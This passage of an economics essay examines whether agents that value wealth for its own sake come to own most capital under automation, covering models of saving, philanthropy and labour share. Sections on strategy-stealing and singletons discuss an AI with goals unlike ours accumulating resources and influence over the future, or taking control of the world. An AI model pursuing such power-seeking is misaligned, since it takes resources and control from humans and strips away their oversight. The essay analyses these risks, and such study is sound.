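The richest end up consuming almost nothing as a share of the total, because when capital earns 3% and the economy grows at 3%, an owner who wants to keep the same share of all wealth has to reinvest the entire return. In the American version of the model, capital receives 30% of output before wear and tear. In the limit, owners spend all of that on replacing and adding machines, and ordinary households consume the other 70%. Michau and colleagues wrote in slides for a July 2024 talk that "Greedy billionaires raise the capital stock". The extra capital raises wages, so ordinary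 households consume more than they would in the egalitarian steady state.

Even this extreme outcome needn't leave the rich owning nearly everything. If ordinary households settle at a quarter of average wealth, for example, together they still own a quarter of the total, and a few enormous fortunes make up the rest.

### A taste that families can lose

A family is unlikely to value wealth for its own sake forever. In another version of the model, only a fifth of households have this preference at any time. On average, a family that has it keeps it for 75 years, or about three generations, and a family without it takes 300 years to acquire it.

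In this version, the fifth of people who value wealth for its own sake own 72% of all wealth rather than all of it. They have $1.23 million each on average, while the others have $120,000. Because of their saving, the economy has about a quarter more capital than it would if nobody loved wealth, and everyone earns a return of about 4% on capital instead of 6%.

About half of the richest 0.1% of households have no love of wealth. Many of them come from families that used to love wealth, and most are now gradually spending what their ancestors saved. Someone who studied only the largest fortunes could easily conclude that love of wealth has little to do with getting rich.

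Households without the preference still add to their wealth if they have more than $250 million, because a descendant might acquire the preference and enjoy owning the fortune. These households are so rare that they barely affect the results over several centuries, and they hold less than 5% of all wealth.

The model comes close to the actual distribution of American wealth, but this is weak evidence that love of wealth is the cause. Michau and colleagues chose the strength of the preference and the value of μ to match the average wealth of the top 1% and the bottom 90%. They also started the simulation with many large fortunes. In the model, 72% of households have no wealth, compared with about 20% of real American households, a gap they attribute to leaving out the savings people keep for emergencies.

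The 75-year average is a serious obstacle for the selection argument. In the earlier example, accumulators needed 230 years to go from 1% of all wealth to half. At this rate of loss, a family has only about a 5% chance of keeping the preference that long. An AI system wouldn't face this problem if its goals stayed fixed, but later owners or developers could change them.

### When everyone loves wealth

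So far, love of wealth has tended to concentrate ownership. Suen finds the opposite when everyone loves wealth to the same degree and extra wealth loses its value as quickly as extra consumption does.

In the earlier example of three households with discount rates of 2%, 4% and 6%, the most patient ended up with all the capital. If all three also have a mild love of wealth (γ = 0.1) and the return settles at 1.5%, the most patient household ends up with wealth worth about 29 years' wages, the next with 4.3 years' and the least patient with 2.3 years', or 81%, 12% and 7% of the total. An impatient household values each remaining dollar more as its fortune shrinks, so at some point it stops drawing down its wealth.

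Suen's full model has a thousand groups whose discount rates run from 0.8% to 3.5%. More patient people also invest more in their skills and so earn more. To match American wealth inequality, he set the strength of the preference for wealth to a small value, about 0.012. Inequality fell when he made the preference stronger. As he weakened it towards zero, the most patient people came closer to owning everything.

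A stronger preference for wealth makes everyone save more, and the rich respond most, which by itself would increase inequality. But the extra saving lowers the return, and patient households react more strongly to a lower return than impatient ones. In Suen's calculations this second effect is larger, so inequality falls. Luo and Young (2004), in *The Wealth Distribution and the Demand for Status*, also found that a taste for wealth reduces wealth inequality, though it increases inequality in consumption. In their model, people are equally patient but have different luck with their earnings.

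These findings don't help people who don't value wealth for its own sake. Suppose two households both have a discount rate of 4%, but only one loves wealth. When the return drops below 4%, the household that loves wealth keeps saving, while the other starts to spend its capital. In the long run, the household that loves wealth owns everything, even though it is no more patient and wealth isn't a luxury for it. This case is closer to Patel's argument about a few unusual agents.

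### Can the love of wealth be too strong?

A society can love wealth so much that it makes itself poorer in consumption. Rehme studied a planner who values both consumption and capital on behalf of everyone. Suppose that capital's share of output is 30%, machines wear out at 5% a year, the discount rate is 3% and there is no other growth. Rehme's formulas then give the following results, compared with a society that has no love of wealth:

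| Strength of preference (γ) | Capital | Output | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 2 times as much | 22% higher | 5% higher |
| 2 | 5.8 times as much | 69% higher | 25% lower |

Consumption is highest when γ is about 0.26. When γ is 2, so many machines wear out that replacing them takes most of the economy's output. People then lose about 2.7% a year on their capital after wear and tear, but they keep using their wages to replenish it because they like owning it.

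Rehme also claims that no optimal plan exists above the critical value, which is 0.26 in this example. He compares a planner above that value to someone who wants to build ever more pyramids. This appears to be a mistake. An optimal plan must not leave valuable wealth unused forever, so the discounted value of the capital stock has to shrink to zero over time. Capital and consumption are constant in Rehme's steady state, so discounting at 3% a year meets that condition however large γ is. He reaches the opposite conclusion by splitting the condition into three factors and taking the limit of each separately, which doesn't work when one factor grows without bound while another shrinks to zero.

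Michau and colleagues also contradict Rehme. In their model, an egalitarian steady state always exists, even when the love of wealth is intense, and if the preference is strong enough, that state has more capital than the golden rule level. In Rehme's own formulas, the planner still has a best plan as γ rises without limit, but consumption falls towards zero.

But people who love wealth this much may not need more machines. Michau and colleagues show that if people want financial wealth and not physical capital, a bubble can satisfy them. An asset with no underlying value could rise in price as the economy grows, and people could enjoy owning it without maintaining unproductive machines. So accumulators' effect on what an economy produces depends on what they count as wealth. An accumulator will have data centres built if it wants data centres, but might be content with an expensive token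 if it wants the largest balance.

### What the models assume about labour

Rehme, Suen, and Michau and colleagues all assume that production needs human workers as well as capital. In Rehme's model, each person supplies a fixed amount of labour. Suen lets people divide their time between working and training. Michau and colleagues give every household the same earnings. In each model, adding capital without adding workers lowers the return on capital.

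This need not happen under full automation because, as Patel said in June, "the investment can just be done by the robots". If the return stays well above the growth rate of wages, two of the more reassuring results fail.

One conclusion in doubt is that the richest consume a vanishing share of output. In the example with the $31 million threshold, suppose the return stays at 5% and wages keep growing at 2%. The consumption of a household far above the threshold would eventually grow about 1 percentage point a year faster than wages, doubling relative to them about every 70 years. The household would still spend a shrinking fraction of its wealth, but households like it would take a growing share of all consumption. The high wages of the inegalitarian steady state would also be in doubt, because they depend on workers receiving 70% of output. If labour's share were 1%, the same calculation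 would leave ordinary households with 1% of output to consume, although output might be far larger.

Suen finds that a shared love of wealth protects less patient households. When the return is constant and wages are negligible, each household spends ρ / (1 + γ) of its wealth a year, where ρ is its discount rate and γ is the weight it puts on wealth relative to consumption. If everyone has a γ of 1, households with discount rates of 2% and 4% spend 1% and 2%. The gap between their growth rates shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1 but never closes. If the more patient group started with 1% of all wealth, it would take about 460 years to own half, compared with 230 if nobody valued wealth for its own sake.

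## Can those who want wealth for some other purpose keep up?

In the models above, households without a love of wealth fell behind because they wanted to spend on themselves. Someone saving for a distant purpose may not have that problem. For example, a woman who wants to fund a campaign to eradicate malaria doesn't want to spend the money on a bigger house, so until she pays for the campaign, she has as much reason to save as someone who values wealth for its own sake.

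Suppose a philanthropist and someone who values wealth for its own sake each own 1% of all wealth. Both earn 5% a year and reinvest all of it, while everyone else's wealth grows at 3%. The philanthropist plans to spend her whole fortune in year 200. After the two owners die, their trustees will follow their instructions exactly.

| Year | Intrinsic accumulator | Philanthropist | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
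| 0 | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 100 | 7% | 7% | 87% |
| 200, before she spends | 26% | 26% | 47% |
| 200, after she spends | 36% | 0% | 64% |
| 300 | 80% | 0% | 20% |

In the last two rows, she buys things people use up, such as medicines. If she gave away her shares and machines instead, the accumulator would still have 26% just after the gift and reach 73% by year 300.

For a while, she can even be richer than an agent that loves wealth. The wealth-lover in the earlier example, with a discount rate of 3% and a γ of 2, still enjoyed some consumption and spent 1% of its wealth a year. By year 200 it would have less than a seventh of the philanthropist's fortune. Loving wealth gives an agent no advantage over her while she is saving, and the accumulator ends up richer because she eventually stops.

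It isn't obvious that she should stop in year 200, or in any other year. Suppose that saving a life costs $5,000 today and that the cost rises by 2% a year. If she invests $5,000 at 5% for fifty years, she will have about $61,000. A life will then cost about $13,600 to save, so she can save four or five people instead of one. Waiting is better as long as the return exceeds the growth rate of the cost plus the rate at which she discounts lives saved later. Here she would prefer giving now only if she discounted later lives by more than 3% a year.

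But the calculation comes out the same way the next year and the year after, so a perfectly patient philanthropist keeps postponing the gift until returns fall or the opportunity closes. If neither happens, she never helps anyone, and her fortune grows as a miser's would.

### Philanthropy, influence and a longer life

In the June conversation with Patel, Trammell credited the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the idea that a total utilitarian can always use more capital. Bostrom pointed out how much of the stars' energy goes unused. A future civilisation could surround stars with solar collectors, known as Dyson spheres, and use the power to run happy simulated minds.

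A utilitarian philanthropist who values the thousandth star as much as the first would keep staking everything on the favourable bet described earlier, and would almost certainly go broke. A large group of utilitarians could avoid this by taking separate bets and sharing the winnings after each round, but that wouldn't protect them from a war or market crash that hit all of them at once.

People who want influence are in a different position because they care about their share of the money. Imagine two religious movements that each have $1 billion, earn 5% a year and expect the size of their funds to decide a contest between them in fifty years. If one spends half its money on hospitals today, it will have about $6 billion by then, while its rival will have about $12 billion. Neither can safely be the first to stop saving, and faster growth doesn't help because it multiplies both funds equally.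 As Trammell noted, the utilitarian isn't in this kind of arms race, because someone else's fortune doesn't make the happy minds she pays for any less valuable.

The last motive is a longer life. Someone who cares only about their own consumption treats the risk of dying much like a discount rate, because they may not be around to enjoy what they save. Such a person spends 3% of their wealth a year if they have a discount rate of 1%, a 2% chance of dying each year and the logarithmic tastes of the earlier examples. If medicine cuts their risk of dying to 0.1%, they spend 1.1%, and at a return of 5% their wealth grows at 3.9% a year instead of 2%.

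A wealth-lover with a γ of 2 who faces the same risks and cares as little about what happens after death spends a third as much in each case. Longer life therefore cuts the gap between their growth rates from 2 percentage points to about 0.7. Wealth-lovers who started with 1% of all wealth would still come to own half, but it would take them about 630 years instead of 230.

Imas agreed in June that living forever would change much of his account of tycoons. When he pointed out that tycoons had built libraries, Patel replied that they built them because they were going to die.

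### Shares that stop changing

In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, Christiano (2014) made the general case for patient agents of every kind. Christiano, who works on AI safety, focused more on which values resources serve than on which people control them. Resources "serve" a value if their owner uses them to promote it, whether it is the welfare of all beings or one person's self-interest.

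He began with a model that he called naive, in which this year's resources produce next year's, and whoever controls resources this year also controls what they produce. Groups that prefer to spend early lose ground until groups with extremely patient values control most resources. After that, everyone who is left invests everything, so nobody gains on anyone else. A group that holds 1% can then expect to keep 1% for a very long time.

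The model doesn't describe the present world. Christiano thought most of the reasons for this depend on people being the most important resource, since nobody can own the next generation. He expected machine intelligence to weaken each of these reasons.

| Why a 1% share fades today | What machine intelligence might change |
|---|---|
| Each generation forms its own values | Owners could probably choose the values of new machines |
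| Most income goes to wages, so 1% of capital earns about 0.3% of world income | An owner of 1% of the machines also gets 1% of the income from labour |
| Governments tax or confiscate the returns | Machines that share the owner's values might gain political representation |
| Owners die and their successors want slightly different things | A machine with the same values could manage the fortune indefinitely |

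However, wages reduce an owner's share of the capital only if workers save enough of them, a condition that also arose in the 1960s debate about workers' saving.

Christiano also considered accidental losses. Some destroy wealth, which just lowers everyone's growth rate. Others transfer one owner's wealth to a lucky stranger. He argued that in a machine economy these lucky strangers would also be machines, and that someone who owned 1% of everything would own about 1% of them.

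If he is right, those who value wealth for its own sake have no permanent advantage over those who patiently build it for some other purpose. The division of wealth just after machines reach human ability would matter a great deal, because it might never change much again. Christiano found this plausible but far from certain. He also worried that a large share of wealth could pass during the transition to machines whose values are nothing like ours.

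### Copying the accumulator's strategy

Five years later, posting as paulfchristiano (2019), he turned the idea into an assumption that other arguments could use in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that if an AI with goals unlike ours finds a way to gain influence over the distant future, a group of humans with similar resources could do something analogous and gain a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning resources that can serve almost any goal later. For example, if the AI buys chips and power stations, the humans can buy them too and decide afterwards what to do with them.

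The name comes from game theory. In some games, an extra move never hurts a player. If the second player had a winning strategy in such a game, the first player could make any move and then win by following that strategy, so the second player can't have one.

Humans care about the present as well as the distant future, and Christiano conceded that this could give an AI an advantage. He thought the advantage would occur only once and wouldn't change the basic dynamics. Suppose humans own 99% of all wealth and an AI owns 1%. The humans spend 90% of theirs on themselves and invest the rest permanently, while the AI invests everything. The AI then owns about 9% of the remaining wealth, and its share stays the same if both invest equally well from then on.

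Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, replied that humans could still lose much of the future's value to a one-time advantage. For example, if humans invested only a hundredth of their wealth, the AI would end up with half. The result also depends heavily on the spending happening only once. If three generations in a row each spent nine-tenths of what they inherited, the AI would own 91%.

Wei Dai's second objection is harder to quantify. Humans may be unable to understand a complex strategy well enough to copy it, and an AI assistant that defers to its owner's mistakes will do worse than a rival that doesn't have to. paulfchristiano shared part of this concern, particularly that people would hand their resources to some AI that seemed like a good idea at the time. He had proposed strategy-stealing as an assumption for the sake of argument, so showing that humans could do it is a separate task.

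Those who want wealth for some other purpose, and are willing to wait, have their best chance of keeping up in space settlement. Imagine two civilisations that start sending out self-copying probes at the same time. One wants only to spread. The other wants to fill the galaxies with happy lives, but it can spread first and create those lives later, so its probes need only carry some extra instructions. If the instructions slow a probe by one part in a trillion, it will be a hundredth of a light-year behind after a journey of ten billion light-years, which would matter much less than chance.

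Even this tiny handicap would eventually decide the outcome if there were always more galaxies to settle. But the expansion of space puts all but a limited number permanently out of reach, so the competition to settle them will end. Computers can also check copies of their goals against each other, which makes the probes less likely to lose their original purpose for spreading. The argument is weaker if civilisations have to keep fighting over the galaxies they have settled, because defence could then use up the resources set aside for happy lives.

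### Costs that recur every year

The growth of fortunes has no fixed end point like the edge of the reachable universe, so small annual costs have longer to add up. If pursuing another purpose lowers a fortune's annual growth rate by d, then after t years the fortune is e^(−dt) times what it would otherwise have been. After 200 years, lowering growth by 0.01 percentage points leaves 98% of that amount, lowering it by one point leaves 14%, and lowering it by two points leaves 2%.

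Some goals require spending money soon. A philanthropist who wants to help people who are ill today can't do so with a larger fund in 2200. If she gives away 1% of her wealth each year and reinvests the rest, her wealth will grow about one percentage point a year more slowly than if she reinvested everything, for as long as she keeps giving. Parents who want a good life for their own children are in much the same position.

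Moral limits on investing can have a similar effect. An investor who refuses to own weapons makers, or AI companies that she considers reckless, may earn less than one who will own anything. If this costs her half a percentage point a year, she will have 37% as much as the other investor after 200 years. It may cost her nothing if the companies she avoids are no more profitable than the rest. But an owner who insists on human oversight of every decision could lose far more than half a point a year once machines can make most decisions faster than people.

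Changes in values are a different problem, because they needn't slow the fortune's growth. If there is a 1% chance each year that a foundation's trustees abandon the founder's purpose, the chance that the purpose survives for 200 years is about 13%, however well the investments do. And if Mill was right about how people come to love money, trustees who spend their careers protecting an endowment may start to value it for its own sake. Intrinsic accumulators would then control the philanthropist's fortune, even though no one had taken it from her.

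If the two rival religious movements both keep saving because neither dares to stop, they keep up with a miser but never do what they wanted the money for. If each instead spends 2% of its fund every year on winning converts, their efforts may cancel out, while a miser who spends nothing on the dispute outgrows both.

### Does competition leave anything but growth?

All these costs feature in a more pessimistic argument, which is that competition gradually removes everything that doesn't contribute to growth. Bostrom set it out in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined minds that can copy themselves, some of which spend part of their resources on things worth having for their own sake, such as art, play and conversation. Others spend everything on making more copies, and in time they crowd out the rest. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the same worry in *Can goodness compete?*

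Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, compared the process to a 1960s experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman repeatedly copied a virus's RNA in test tubes that supplied everything it needed. Strands that had lost their unnecessary genes copied faster, and a much shorter strand eventually displaced the original. Sotala expects technology to loosen the constraints on human bodies and minds in the same way, so that people are tempted to shed whatever they no longer need. Those who refuse may be outcompeted.

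But a person who values music can go without concerts for fifty years and invest the money, whereas a long strand in Spiegelman's test tubes couldn't put off copying the extra genes that slowed it down. Competition removes what an agent can't postpone, along with whatever it forgets while it waits. Those losses could still be large, because a life with all its friendships and pleasures postponed is a poor one, and the people who agreed to it might not be the ones who eventually enjoyed the proceeds.

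The other reply is that someone could stop the race. Bostrom argued that under some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which traits gave an advantage. *The Future of Darwinism*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, reports that he thinks it "more likely true than not" that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, his word for a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could protect people who choose to spend. But it could also come from the first general AI to take control of the world, and the outcome would then depend on that AI's goals.

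### Saving for a share of AI labour

People who have no love of wealth and no great cause might also start saving like accumulators if they expected their wealth to determine their place in an automated economy. Maresca (2025) models this in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. The households in the model care only about consumption and discount the future by about 1% a year. They believe AI may replace all human labour, but don't know whether or when it will. If it does, each household from then on receives the wages of a number of AI workers that depends on how much capital the household owned when the replacement happened.

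The parameter λ measures how much wealth counts in the allocation. At λ = 0 every household gets the same number of AI workers. At λ = 1 a household that is 10% richer than the others gets 10% more, and at λ = 2 it gets 21% more. Maresca based the chance of this happening in each year on two sets of forecasts, one by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting site Metaculus. The model then gives these one-year interest rates at the start:

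| λ | Cotra's forecasts | Metaculus forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% |

Most of the increase comes from the fact that wealth affects the allocation at all. Interest rates rise because owning capital now brings a better place in the allocation as well as the ordinary return, while lending money brings only interest. Nobody will lend unless the interest makes up for the lost place. All the saving also adds machines, which lowers their ordinary return and widens the gap between that return and the interest rate.

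At λ = 1, households start by saving about 80% of what the economy produces. At λ = 0, they run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be much richer later. Maresca calls the savings figures extreme and expects real households to respond less. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, but even the direction depends on people expecting AI to arrive and thinking that their wealth on that day will matter. The motive to save also ends once AI arrives and the model has assigned the workers, because extra wealth no longer improves anyone's place, whereas a person or AI that values wealth for its own sake would go on saving as before.

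Maresca describes the competition as a form of prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by competing but all would be better off if nobody did. The households in his model start with equal wealth and make identical choices, so they all give up consumption and none gets ahead.

That description can mislead because Maresca's model assumes that saving can't change when AI arrives or how many AI workers there are. In reality, savings pay for data centres and research, which could bring AI sooner and make more of it available, so households that saved a great deal might all end up better off. Maresca acknowledges that the pace of AI development probably depends on investment, but he leaves to later work a version of the model in which households can build more AI labour.

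## What happens to returns, wages and production as accumulators grow?

When accumulators save, they add to the world's capital, and plentiful things tend to become cheap. On this basis, Imas objected to Patel in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* that returns would fall and the rich would then consume more, though he accepted that data centres earn very high returns now.

Some accumulators would keep reinvesting at any return, but a low return would still slow the growth of their share of wealth. In the earlier comparison of people who reinvest 90% and 50% of their returns, the gap in growth rates shrinks to 0.4 percentage points when capital earns only 1%. If the group reinvesting 90% starts with 1% of all wealth, it then needs more than a thousand years to own half.

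### When extra capital lowers its own return

As long as production needs workers, each extra machine adds less than the one before. How much less depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to wages and firms use 0.5% more machines per worker in response, the elasticity is 0.5. Economists call capital and labour complements when the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

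Suppose that 40% of the whole economy's income goes to capital and 60% to labour, as in the bakery, and that capital per worker then doubles.

| Elasticity | Return on capital, relative to wages | New capital share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls by 75% | 25% |
| 1 | Falls by 50% | 40% |
| 1.25 | Falls by 43% | 43% |
| 10 | Falls by 7% | 55% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the number of machines raises wages by more than half and cuts the owners' total income by about a fifth. Trammell and Patel compare such owners to people who own the oases in a desert and dig so many new ones that water becomes almost worthless.

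Most of the evidence puts the elasticity below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong support for a low elasticity in the United States. They also note that among the most advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Research described in a World Economic Forum article (2015) found elasticities below 1 in both manufacturing and services.

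In a well-known dissent, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman put the elasticity at about 1.25 and concluded that cheaper computers and robots had led firms to replace workers, according to Equitable Growth's *Technology and the decline in the U.S. labor share of income*. Part of the fall in the American labour share that they set out to explain comes from bookkeeping. Noahpinion's *roundup 86 unintended consequences* reports that a 1986 tax reform encouraged business owners to relabel their earnings as profit. Correcting for this raises the corporate labour share in 2017 by about 0.9 percentage points.

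Even if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor were 1.25, capital's share of income would rise slowly as capital accumulated. Capital per worker would have to grow to about 450,000 times its current level to raise that share from 40% to 90%. With an elasticity of 10, it would have to grow to only 18 times its current level. The selection argument therefore depends on machines that replace people far more easily than any have so far.

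We can't tell from past estimates whether such machines are coming, because no industry has yet done without labour. Trammell said in June that about half the value of American computers and electronics goes to capital when you count the whole supply chain, which leaves the other half for labour.

The return need not fall as machines accumulate if machines can build more machines without human help. In a simple model from Trammell's essay for Forethought, a robot that spends all its time building makes A new robots a year. If a fraction s of robots do this work and a fraction δ wear out each year, the number of robots grows at a rate of sA − δ. For example, if A is 2, half the robots build and a tenth wear out, the stock grows by 90% a year. The millionth robot can build as many copies as the first because the work requires no human labor.

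A single task that only people can do might be enough to stop this. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers an economy that combines mental and physical work. If physical work has a weight of 20% in production and an essential part of it can never be automated, workers keep 20% of all income however much computing power there is. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, mainly because no essential task in its model resists automation for ever. As data help firms automate the remaining tasks, capital's share of income approaches 100%, even though tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

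### How high must the return stay?

The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, thinks Trammell and Patel conclude too quickly that labour's share of income will fall to zero if capital can easily replace labour. He describes an intermediate case in which capital's share rises to perhaps 70% and stays there.

If people can still do some useful work, labour's share approaches zero only if capital grows without limit relative to labour. For that to happen, Albrecht argues, capital must always earn enough to cover its depreciation and the return savers demand for waiting. He suggests that AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because better models make it obsolete. If savers also want 3%, every new machine has to earn 33% of its price each year.

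Albrecht also notes that "robots building robots" could mean that robots need fewer workers, use less of the scarce energy and material, are cheaper to build, or are easier to move. Each of these would raise the amount of capital the economy ends up with, but none guarantees that capital will grow forever.

He is right that a rising capital share needn't reach 100%. But his 33% return is easier to sustain than it sounds, because obsolescence also makes new machines cheaper. Suppose a machine costs $100 and has to earn $33 this year. If it loses 30% of its value from obsolescence alone, an equally good machine will cost $70 next year and have to earn only about $23. Investors will keep adding machines as long as the value of what a machine does falls more slowly than its price.

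The 3% also depends on who is saving. In the earlier example of three households, the return fell until only the most patient one would hold capital. A person who loves wealth may accept an even lower return, because owning the machine is part of the reward. Accumulators are therefore the most likely to keep building machines after everyone else stops.

### Returns in robots and returns in concerts

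Patel suggested in June that returns could fall only if growth slowed. Trammell disagreed, because the number of machines could grow quickly while their price fell faster.

Suppose one robot can become 100 robots within a year. Measured in robots, the return is about 10,000%. But if a robot costs as much as 1,000 concert tickets today and only 10.5 tickets next year, the 100 robots will be worth 1,050 tickets, a return of 5% measured in tickets.

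Saving therefore earns an ordinary return for someone who wants to hear more music and an extremely high one for someone who wants robots. Many economic models can't represent this difference because they have a single good, output, that people can turn into either machines or consumption at a fixed rate. According to Trammell, capital goods have become much cheaper relative to consumption goods in recent decades.

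Patel cited a result by the economist Chad Jones that spending on computing has shrunk as a share of the economy, even though the world has vastly more transistors than it used to. Trammell's pessimistic version of Moore's law is that the value of computation halves every 18 months. But Patel noted that an H100, a chip widely used for AI, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, although better chips have since appeared. Demand from new uses has, at least for now, grown faster than the supply of computing power.

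Imas could therefore be right about people who save in order to consume. If they run out of uses for robots, they won't save even for a 10,000% return in robots. An agent that wants robots still would, and it might eventually own almost all of them. Whether it would also own most of the world's wealth depends on how much a robot is worth by then.

### What happens to the labour share in a toy economy

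Trammell's essay for Forethought has a formula for this. It adds human work to the machine-made goods described earlier:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here u is a person's benefit, K is the amount of machine-made goods and L is the amount of human work, such as concerts. Machine-made goods can add up to 10 to u, and human work can add up to 1. Prices are proportional to the benefit of one more unit, which is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human work.

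Suppose L stays at 1. When K is 5, another unit of machine-made goods adds about 0.067, so all five units are worth about 0.34. The human work is worth about 0.37, so labour receives 52% of income. When K is 10, another unit adds so little that all ten are worth less than 0.005, and labour receives 99%. So labour can receive nearly all the income even though people care much less about concerts than about everything else.

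Suppose everyone also has a use for capital that is worth 0.1 per unit no matter how much capital they put into it, such as a philanthropic project that turns each unit into another happy artificial mind. The value of machine-made goods then can't fall below 0.1 per unit.

| Machine-made goods (K) | Labour share, original tastes | Labour share with the extra use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 52% | 42% |
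| 10 | 99% | 27% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 4% |

Only a few people need to have the extra use. In an example with 100 people, each starts with 10 units of machine-made goods and can supply one unit of human work. Ninety-nine have the original tastes, and one is an accumulator with the extra use. He sells his work and buys about 160 more units of machine-made goods, which makes them about five times as expensive. Labour's share is still 94%.

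If the accumulator's machines then multiply while everyone else's output stays the same, he has no reason to sell what they make, so the price doesn't fall. Labour's share of income falls from 94% to 50% once his machines make about 15,000 units, and to below 2% once they make a million. By then almost everything produced is for one person, but the other 99 can still buy exactly as much as before.

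A small class of accumulators could redirect production this way without persuading anyone else to want fewer concerts. They only need a use for machines that doesn't run out, and enough machines of their own for that use to outweigh everything else in the economy.

### Will people go on paying for people?

Imas's case for human-intrinsic goods begins with how people's spending changes as they get richer. *What will be scarce?* cites research attributing more than 75% of the historical shift in spending and jobs between sectors to rising incomes, and about a quarter to changing prices. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, but the ratio is much larger for dining out, entertainment and education.

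Machines may also struggle to supply what rich people want. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and that of an AI-made print by 21%. People seemed to assume that the AI could always make another. If people enjoy owning something partly because others can't have it, producing more of it won't satisfy that desire.

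Imas thinks the examples to focus on are service jobs such as doctors and baristas, rather than ballerinas and other performers. Software might do a doctor's paperwork and work out the diagnosis, but patients might still pay more for a person to explain it and comfort them. Starbucks tried running its cafés with fewer workers and more machines, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas. Education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States.

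Imas argues that the decline of craftsmen doesn't count against his view, since most people bought machine-made shirts and chairs only because they couldn't afford anything else. Once such things cost almost nothing, people may again spend their money on goods with a human maker. He expects that labour's share may fall but remain substantial.

The 50 million jobs are weaker evidence than they look, since most of them exist partly because machines can't yet do the work. To know how many would survive once machines can, economists would have to measure how much more people would pay to have a human do each job. Imas himself says nobody has collected such data.

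Trammell expects people's preference for work done by humans to slow the fall in labour's share of income but not stop it. One of his reasons is that machines can supply what he calls contest goods, such as armies, cybersecurity and advertising, whose value depends on having more than a rival. If all competing firms double their advertising budgets, none of them gains customers, but a firm that then cuts back risks losing some.

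In the simplest case, doubling the supply of a contest good, such as weapons or legal work, halves its price, so its share of spending stays the same. If the largest army always wins, the value of another weapon may not fall, and military spending could take a growing share of the economy. But if a court case depends mainly on the evidence, both sides eventually stop gaining from more legal work, and the share spent on it falls. Contests therefore help capital only when outspending a rival still brings an advantage.

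### New products, and what Hubmer found

Trammell's most important argument is that new products can draw spending away from existing ones. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 who expect people to run out of uses for horses, cheese and yurts and eventually spend nearly all their money on singers. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on singers, mainly because people invented cars, smartphones and other things that no number of horses could replace. Similarly, the share of American soda sales held by Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today as competitors developed other drinks.

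The best evidence comes from Joachim Hubmer (2023), which Trammell discusses in his essay for Forethought. Hubmer studied the American labour share using a model with 362 kinds of goods. He found that capital goods became cheaper relative to consumption goods, and that richer people spent a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. Both trends should have helped workers, but labour's share fell anyway because technological change created new uses for capital faster than those trends could raise the demand for labour.

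Imas emphasises that demand for labour-intensive goods grows with income, even if technology has the opposite effect. Trammell thinks that what rich people buy today is a poor guide to what everyone will buy once they are that rich, because inventors will have created new products by then. The evidence favours Trammell's view that the labour share will fall, but it is little help in estimating how far, because Hubmer's data come from an economy in which people still had to make the new products.

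New products can also help keep labour valuable. *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences* (2019) presents a model in which people keep moving on to more sophisticated goods. Automating these goods takes better and better machines, which remain scarce, so labour keeps a substantial share of income. This could explain why labour has kept such a share over the past two centuries. The model would be less reassuring if AI systems could design the better machines and robots could build them in large numbers.

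A steady supply of new products also weakens Imas's original objection about saving. Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, points out that people spread their spending over more products as the range grows, so they tire of each one more slowly. If the range grows at a rate of n, the return that people need in order to save falls from the earlier ρ + σg to

ρ + σ(g − n)

Suppose the discount rate (ρ) is 2%, curvature (σ) is 3 and consumption grows at 2% a year (g). With no new products, people need a return of 8% to keep saving. If the range of products grows by 1% a year, they need only 5%. Returns could therefore fall somewhat before ordinary people stopped saving.

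### Time and status

People also need time to enjoy what they buy. Many would rather watch a good film than a mediocre play, even if the play were free. Trammell argues that as machine-made entertainment improves, people will give up more enjoyment by spending an evening on anything else.

In his example, a person spends a fraction L of their time on human performances and gets a benefit of

(1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

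where N is the quality of machine-made entertainment. Once N(1 − e^(−K)) is above 1, an hour with the machine is always better, and the person has no reason to attend a human performance at all. This is too extreme as a prediction, because the formula leaves no room for getting bored. Someone who had spent all day with machines might value an hour with a friend more highly. But the basic problem is real: machines can multiply, whereas every human performance has to compete for the same 24 hours.

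Imas expects the desire for status to support human work, but it could also support machines. Rich people can show off with a rocket company as well as with a large staff or a famous painting. Suppose that two equally rich rivals both want admiration and each earn 5% a year. The first spends half his return on rare human-made things, while the second puts all of his into companies that impress people. After a century, the first has about 12 times his original fortune and the second has about 130 times, so the second has about eleven times as much money with which to decide what the economy produces.

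This is a serious problem for any prediction based on what rich people buy today. Experiments and household surveys measure the tastes of many people, but spending depends on the tastes of whoever has the money. If wealth moves towards people who compete through investment, or towards AI systems with no preference for human company, human-intrinsic goods could become a smaller share of spending even if nobody liked them less.

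### How wages can rise while labour's share falls

For most people, purchasing power matters more than labour's share of income. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods and services and pays 60 to its workers. If production rises to 1,000 and wages double to 120, workers can buy twice as much, although their share has fallen from 60% to 12%.

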